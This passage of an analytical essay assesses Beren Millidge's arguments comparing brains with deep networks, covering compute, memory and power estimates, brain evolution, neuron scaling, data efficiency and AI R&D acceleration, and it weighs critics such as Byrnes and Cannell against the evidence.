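The H100's 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is twice Carlsmith's central figure, so Millidge's claim is reasonable, although it would take 50 H100s to reach the top of the range. But Carlsmith assumes ample memory and bandwidth, and warns that real machines may not have them. His example is Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation, which had no room to store 10,000 TB of synaptic strengths and had to regenerate the wiring at every step. An H100 that handles one example at a time reaches only 6.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. It matches the brain's estimated speed only by processing a large batch of examples together, which a brain can't do.

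Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks even 10¹⁵ is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) puts the upper limit at 10¹⁴, using the lower synapse count and one operation per signal. He expects the true requirement to be well below that, because a program can do what neurons do without simulating them. Simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor is a very slow way to multiply two numbers. He gives 75% odds that a gaming PC with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, could run a human-level AI at human speed.

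That card has only 24 GB of memory, so Byrnes needs a very low estimate of how much a person knows. He supposes that about a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge a language model has. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to 100 GB and that it holds about 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. These guesses imply about 1 GB for a tenth of the cortex and 10 GB for all of it. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his odds the same, although 100 GB would not fit on the card.

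At 4.7 bits each, 150 trillion synapses could hold about 88,000 GB, thousands of times more than Byrnes's original figure. Both numbers could be right, because Byrnes's figure measures the information actually stored rather than the capacity to store it. Byrnes suggests that a learner needs the spare capacity to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses, and that most of it could be discarded once the model is finished.

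Jacob Cannell, whose writing on brains and hardware strongly influenced Millidge's post, replied that compression increases the computation needed per answer, because a compact model has to use all its weights each time, while a larger, sparser one can look up only what it needs. He thinks a GPU would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to run a brain, because it would have to fill the gaps in the brain's sparse wiring with zeros and multiply by those too. Bandwidth alone would require about 100 RTX 4090s for a single brain. Byrnes answered that GPT-3 appeared to get at least as much thinking out of each operation as the brain does, so he couldn't see what the extra synapses contributed.

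Another reader objected that Byrnes assumes his conclusion, because his calculation works only if GPT-3 already stored everything a person needs for language. That was a fair criticism in 2023. ZAYA1-8B is now some evidence for Byrnes's view, since it does well at competition mathematics and would take up only 8 GB at one byte per weight. But mathematics depends less on stored facts than most of what people do.

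### Power

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, at least 35 times as much as a brain. Storing 10 to 30 trillion one-byte weights takes enough H100s to draw 88 to 263 kW, or 4,400 to 13,000 times a brain's 20 watts. But those chips could run a batch of 295 copies at full speed, which in the ideal case cuts the power per copy to 0.3 to 0.9 kW, or 15 to 45 times a brain's.

Chips can use less energy than a brain for the same task. If a person takes an hour to write a page, the brain uses 20 watts × 3,600 seconds = 72,000 joules. A model with 32 billion active parameters does about 64 billion operations per token. On H100s running at a tenth of their top speed, this uses about 0.23 joules per token, or 230 joules for a page of 1,000 tokens. Even if the model first generates 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 11,500 joules, less than a sixth of what the brain used. This comparison leaves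 out cooling, the rest of the writer's body, and the quality of the page.

The model does well on energy use because it is much smaller than a brain. Byrnes doubts that energy efficiency matters much. He pointed out to Cannell that even a machine that used 1,000 times a brain's power would cost only about $2 an hour to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell replied that efficiency matters a great deal for robots, and that the world's electricity supply could run only 250 million machines that used that much power.

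### Whether the brain is near its physical limits

Cannell argues that the brain is close to the best possible 10-watt computer, at least among conventional designs. He starts from Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reliable bits need more, and Cannell uses about 10⁻¹⁹. He then pictures any wire or nerve fibre as a chain of tiles a nanometre long, each of which copies the bit to the next and pays the energy cost again. By his estimate, the brain has 10¹⁸ nanometres of wiring that carries about 10 bits a second:

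10 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt

Cannell adds another 0.1 to 1 watt for the calculations at the synapses, bringing the total to within about a factor of ten of the brain's actual power use. If he is right, AI that equals the brain will have used up most of the possible gains in hardware efficiency, and further progress should be gradual. According to *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Cannell was disputing Yudkowsky's claim that the brain falls short of the thermodynamic limit by about six orders of magnitude.

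In 2023 a reader who felt unable to judge the physics offered a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, promising to reward arguments that advanced the debate, whichever side they supported. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that each signal involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions that the cell then has to pump back out. He could not see how anything so wasteful could be near the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse has to store, multiply and update a weight, and that doing this accurately with noisy particles requires many of them.

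The objection about wires was more damaging. One entrant worked out the heat loss in 100 metres of coaxial cable. If 1 watt goes in, 0.906 watts turn into heat, and the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second:

0.906 ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits/s × 10⁵ mm) ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre

Cannell's minimum was about 10⁻¹⁴, around 175 times higher. Byrnes explained that the tile model fails because the voltage on a short wire rises everywhere at practically the same time, so no energy is needed to copy the signal from tile to tile. A thick cable is a poor guide to what is practical in a brain or on a chip, but it shows that Cannell's figure is not a physical limit.

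Four entrants, including Byrnes, won $150 each. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, reported becoming "much more skeptical" of them in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Two physicists had earlier expressed similar doubts. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert expected the machinery that moves a bit along a nerve fibre to be very far from that limit.

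This doesn't undermine Millidge's thesis, which doesn't require the brain to be near any limit. The thesis requires only that moving data is resource-intensive and that a brain moves much less of it by keeping its weights where it uses them.

### Whether the algorithms are alike

The thesis depends on brains and deep networks running much the same algorithm, which Byrnes denies. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and notes that dozens of theories about what the layers do contradict one another. He argues that someone could turn a correct and complete theory into a program that learns whatever a person can learn, but the existing simulations are toys. He concludes that the cortex runs a very different learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. He expects that algorithm to reach human level on about one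 gaming GPU, even for training, and thinks language models will never scale to superintelligence.

Researchers could have missed such an algorithm even if it is simple. Byrnes compares finding it to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still open when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that many proofs are hard to find but look elegant in hindsight, and that the algorithm may be like that too. The comparison doesn't show that the cortex runs such an algorithm.

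In an objection to the post, a commenter quoted Millidge's view that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter argued that neurons can't carry out backpropagation in its usual form, so researchers might not recognise a familiar algorithm in the cortex even if it were there. The commenter also pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that scale matters more than design. The quotation adds an expert's opinion but no new evidence. Another reader replied that the alternatives may have reached the same limit because they share the same general approach.

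Brain recordings provide more direct evidence. Neuroscientists have found that activity inside language models partly matches activity in the brain's language areas, and Cannell concludes from this that they compute much the same thing. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which the visual cortex is a convolutional network, but scientists have only invented networks without weight sharing. They would find similar features in similar layers and announce a match, but they would miss weight sharing, one of the most important things about how the cortex works. This seems right, because anything that learns to see will probably detect edges, whatever its learning rule.

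Millidge leaves some room for Byrnes's view by allowing that learning from one example at a time may have given the brain significantly different algorithms, not just different hardware. If so, the hardware explains why the brain learns differently, but engineers who wanted to copy how it learns would still have to discover its algorithms.

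## How brains evolved, and why they learn from little data

In his evolution post, Millidge argues that each new brain region had to work through the regions that already existed, because every animal along the way had to survive with the brain it had. Engineers, by contrast, can design all the parts of a network before they switch any of it on. Millidge compares the connections between brain regions to software interfaces, which let one program use another without depending on its inner workings.

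His story has six steps:

| Problem for the animal | Structure that solves it | Machine-learning counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to touch and smell | Brainstem reflexes | None named |
| Making sense of data from newly evolved eyes | Midbrain feature detectors | Simple statistical learning |
| Linking what it sees to the right reflex | Amygdala and thalamus | Supervised learning with one layer |
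| Finding out when a reflex is wrong | Dopamine system of the basal ganglia | Reinforcement learning with a critic |
| Learning patterns too complex to inherit | Cortex | Self-supervised prediction |
| Making complicated movements | Midbrain motor centres, then motor cortex | Goal-conditioned action plans |

The first animal is a worm on the sea floor. Touch and smell carry so little information that evolution can wire in the correct responses. Eyes produce far more data, and a predator detector is useless until it triggers a response. The easiest solution uses the reflexes the animal already has. Whenever it flinches, its brain strengthens the links between the flinch and the visual features that were active just before. The features act as inputs and the reflexes as labels. The animal can then flee when it sees a predator, before it is bitten.

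Such an animal can only anticipate its reflexes, even when they are wrong. To do better, it needs a separate measure of success, and Millidge suggests the state of its body. The closer its blood sugar, for example, is to a healthy level, the greater the reward. A "critic" then learns to predict future reward by temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the critic's estimate of the reward from situation s, r is the reward that arrives, and s′ is the situation that follows. The constant γ discounts later rewards, and η sets the speed of learning. If the outcome is better than expected, the term in brackets is positive and the estimate rises. Millidge sees this critic as the origin of goal-directed behaviour.

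The cortex comes next. It starts with random connections, learns by predicting its sensory input, and sends the results to the association areas and critic that already handle the midbrain's features. The brainstem needs no rewiring, so evolution can add more cortex when intelligence is an advantage. Millidge says he doesn't know what the cerebellum is for, how planning and long-term memory fit in, or how a learning signal could pass from the cortex to the midbrain. He draws no conclusion in this post about how close AI is to human ability.

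### What the fossils and the lampreys suggest

Neuroscientists broadly agree that new brain circuits build on old ones. Sherman and Usrey (2026), in *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution*, argue that the cortex controls behaviour only through its connections to older motor centres beneath it. Cisek (2022), in *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, proposes something similar for reptiles. The reptilian forerunner of the cortex has no detailed map of visual space, but the midbrain has an excellent one, so the newer region only has to release the right midbrain circuit at the right moment.

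Millidge's order of events is less accurate. The ancestors of lampreys, which are jawless fish, split from ours more than 500 million years ago. Yet lampreys have basal ganglia very similar to a mammal's, according to *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*. They also have a small pallium, the region from which the cortex evolved, with areas for movement, touch and vision. *Five Breakthroughs* reports a consensus that the pallium, basal ganglia, thalamus, cerebellum and tectum (the midbrain's visual centre) emerged with the first vertebrates. Structures that Millidge spreads over four steps therefore probably appeared at about the same time. He also places the basal ganglia, amygdala and hippocampus in the midbrain, but anatomists assign them to the forebrain.

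The six-layered neocortex of mammals did come later, but even it may be less new than Millidge suggests. Columbia University's *Not So Different, You and I* (2026) describes research from Maria Tosches's laboratory suggesting that the neocortex evolved from repurposed ancient cell types.

Dopamine predates the role Millidge gives it. Cisek traces it to animals without basal ganglia, in which high dopamine signalled plentiful food and kept the animal where it was, while low dopamine made it explore. Short bursts of dopamine became a teaching signal in early vertebrates, which is closer to Millidge's account.

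Cisek also describes the mammalian cortex as less self-contained than Millidge does. Loops run from each part of it through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back, and it has direct connections to the spinal cord. But it could expand so easily, he argues, because fibres from the thalamus enter each patch of neocortex from below, whereas in reptiles they run sideways through the sheet. A bigger neocortex therefore doesn't need much more wiring. Cisek calls his own sequence hypothetical, and some of his proposals about what each region does are as speculative as Millidge's.

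### Whether more neurons bring more ability

In his scale post, Millidge argues that animals with more cortex are more capable, as we would expect if evolution can add cortex easily. He expects ability to rise smoothly with the number of neurons, with diminishing returns, and sees no reason for a break at human size because the human brain fits the primate trend. He can't quantify this relationship because nobody has an objective measure of intelligence that works across species. He also thinks the dense packing of primate neurons explains why people are more intelligent than elephants and whales, which have larger brains.

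This works for elephants. In 2014, Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total, but only 5.6 billion were in the cortex, about a third of the human figure. Whales are a harder case. In the same year, Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex. That is more than twice the 16 billion Millidge uses for humans, and nearly twice the roughly 20 billion that the same counting method gives for people.

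Either pilot whales are much more intelligent than they appear, or intelligence depends on something important besides the number of cortical neurons. The number of synapses might be a better measure, as Millidge assumes when he counts parameters. People also have hands, language and writing, so they can build on what earlier generations learned. The trend may be real within primates, but it isn't a scaling law for brains in general.

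### The energy budget and runaway progress

Millidge looks to the brain's energy use for evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns. He says the brain uses 25% of the body's energy, although the usual figure is nearer 20%, and he sees no physical reason why it couldn't use 50%. If more intelligence had been extremely valuable to our ancestors, he reasons, their brains would have evolved to use more energy. Since they didn't, another unit of energy was presumably worth no more in the brain than in muscles or other organs.

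The argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on evolution having reached the best balance, and because it is about survival rather than ability. For example, brains may have stopped growing because large heads make birth dangerous, rather than because larger brains would have added little ability. Millidge partly concedes this when he limits the argument to the ancestral environment.

He expects diminishing returns in machine learning too, since under scaling laws each gain takes more resources than the last. He thinks a runaway process, in which smarter systems make themselves smarter ever faster, would need increasing returns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers some direct evidence on this question. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its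 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

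Progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns, so Millidge's conclusion could be wrong even if he is right about the shape of the scaling curve. Progress speeds up whenever an improvement raises the pace of research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement. METR's estimate suggests that this has been happening at Anthropic, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, one doubling isn't a runaway process, and the effect could still level off.

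### A lifetime of data

A brain-sized model would need an enormous amount of data under the Chinchilla rule, and people get very little. Someone who read 250 words a minute without a break for 80 years would read:

250 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 80 ≈ 10.5 billion words

That is about 14 billion tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 20 times as many, and Zyphra trained ZAYA1-8B on about 1,400 times as many.

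Millidge does the same calculation for vision and says that 60 frames a second for 80 years comes to 2.5 billion images, but that is the number of seconds in 80 years. The correct number of images is about 150 billion, 25 times the size of LAION-5B, the collection of captioned pictures from which Stable Diffusion's training data came. People therefore don't see fewer images than large models do, although most frames are almost identical to the one before. Millidge's comparison with YouTube still holds, because 80 years is about 700,000 hours, roughly what users upload in a day at YouTube's reported rate of 500 hours a minute.

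Millidge offers two explanations for how people learn from so little text. A shortage of data may limit human intelligence, and the brain may compensate by using a huge number of parameters. Or the brain may be much more data-efficient than current models and follow a different scaling law. He prefers the second, though he allows that the first may be partly right.

The Chinchilla formula gives a way to check the first. DeepMind's fit put A at about 406 and B at about 411, so for a model with 18 trillion parameters and 14 billion tokens, the parameter and data terms are:

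406/(1.8 × 10¹³)^0.34 ≈ 0.01

411/(1.4 × 10¹⁰)^0.28 ≈ 0.59

The total is 0.60, compared with about 0.25 for Chinchilla. A brain-sized transformer trained on a lifetime's reading would therefore predict text worse than Chinchilla, which has less than 1/200 as many parameters. Making the transformer larger would hardly help, since nearly all its excess loss comes from the lack of data. This calculation extrapolates the formula far beyond the models DeepMind fitted it to, and people learn from more than text. Still, it makes the first explanation look unlikely on its own.

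Millidge gives four arguments for the second:

- People and animals can seek out the data they need. This matters most for rare events, which a random sample of the internet might hardly include.
- Evolution would have put heavy pressure on data efficiency if data were the main limit. Developers had been limited mostly by compute and had less reason to work on it.
- Mice and small monkeys probably get about as much visual and auditory input as people, yet evolution kept enlarging the visual and auditory cortex. That would be a poor investment if a lack of data made the extra neurons nearly useless.
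- People learn many tasks from fewer examples than models need.

Millidge doesn't consider these arguments definitive. The first is about better data rather than a better learning algorithm. The third doesn't account for lifespan. A mouse lives for about two years, so it gets far less input over its life than a person. The fourth is the strongest evidence that people are efficient, but it doesn't explain why.

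### What evolution passes on

People might also need little data because evolution has already done much of the training. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, describes evolution as an outer loop of learning that runs over generations, and learning within each animal's lifetime as an inner loop. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. If Zador is right, comparing a child with a randomly initialised network is unfair, because the network has to learn what evolution has already given the child.

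The usual reply is that the genome is far too small to hold a trained brain. Zador works this out with round numbers. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, and the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits:

Genome: 2 × (3 × 10⁹) = 6 × 10⁹ bits

Wiring: 37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Specifying the brain's wiring would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Zador rounds this up to six orders of magnitude and calls the mismatch the genomic bottleneck. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes suggests that the genome is more like the code for a learning program than a trained model. In his analogy, a person's lifetime corresponds to the training run, and evolution corresponds to the engineers who write the code.

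The bottleneck limits what evolution can pass on, but the genome still holds 6 billion bits, as much as a language model with 1.7 billion parameters can memorise at 3.6 bits per parameter. But some of those bits have to specify the rest of the body. Zador thinks the bottleneck may even help by favouring simple wiring rules that work in many situations.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much ability can survive this kind of compression. The researchers trained an ordinary network on a task, along with a much smaller "genomic" network. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers used it to rebuild the large network, trained that network further, and repeated the cycle. They then measured how well a rebuilt network performed before it had any training.

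| Task | Compression | Random start | Rebuilt network | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 10% | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 10% | 79% | 98% |
| Classifying small colour photographs | 92-fold | 10% | 76% | 89% |

On the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold still performed almost perfectly from the start. The rebuilt photograph classifiers started from a higher level than random ones but didn't learn any faster. Compression helped somewhat on new tasks. When Shuvaev and colleagues reused only the first layer of the photograph classifier to read house numbers, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy of the layer.

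These results show that a small genome can encode a surprising amount of skill, though the compression is far short of 600,000-fold. The method also writes what each network learned back into its genome, which animals can't do, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge. Evolution can't have encoded algebra or the contents of a newspaper in the genome. For such recent skills and knowledge, it can only have provided a better starting point or a better way of learning.

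### Better algorithms or better data

The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the age of 13. A smaller category allows only 10 million. On the competition's tests, the 2023 winners outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. GPT-BERT, the best entry in 2024, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It scored close to humans on a grammar test but not far above chance on a test of basic world knowledge.

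Imitating childhood more closely didn't help much. Most attempts to improve results by ordering the text from easy to hard failed in 2023, and no 2024 entry that used images as well as text beat the organisers' baselines. Entries that used more computation generally scored higher, partly because entrants could train on the same words many times. Models can evidently learn grammar from much less text than developers use, but BabyLM hasn't shown how they could gain a child's general knowledge from the data a child gets.

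Developers have mostly taken the other route and improved the data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge argues that better data accounts for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also concedes that the term is "probably a bit of a misnomer", because it includes gains from data. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference to larger datasets aimed more closely at the skills that benchmarks measure.

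He says he has no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data with equal compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a similar experiment. The experiment combined public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, less than the 44-fold total that would result if the two gains multiplied.

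This supports Millidge, but only for small models. The largest runs used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the compute used to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Small models may also benefit more from careful data selection because they have less capacity for low-quality data. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains to innovations that help more as compute grows. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would miss much of that benefit.

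In 2022, Millidge saw no fundamental obstacle to building human-level AI within about a decade. By 2025, he had moved slightly towards longer timelines because of the effort going into expert-written examples and practice environments, which he took as a sign that models "still lack the critical core of learning" that general intelligence needs. Patel quotes him approvingly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adding that people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might ever use.

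One reader of Patel's post replied that models can make up for slow learning because many copies can learn in parallel. Even if AI agents need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a job, tens of thousands of copies might collect that data at once, so together they could learn the job sooner than a person would. The reader conceded that this works only for skills that many copies can practise separately, which excludes, for example, winning a war.
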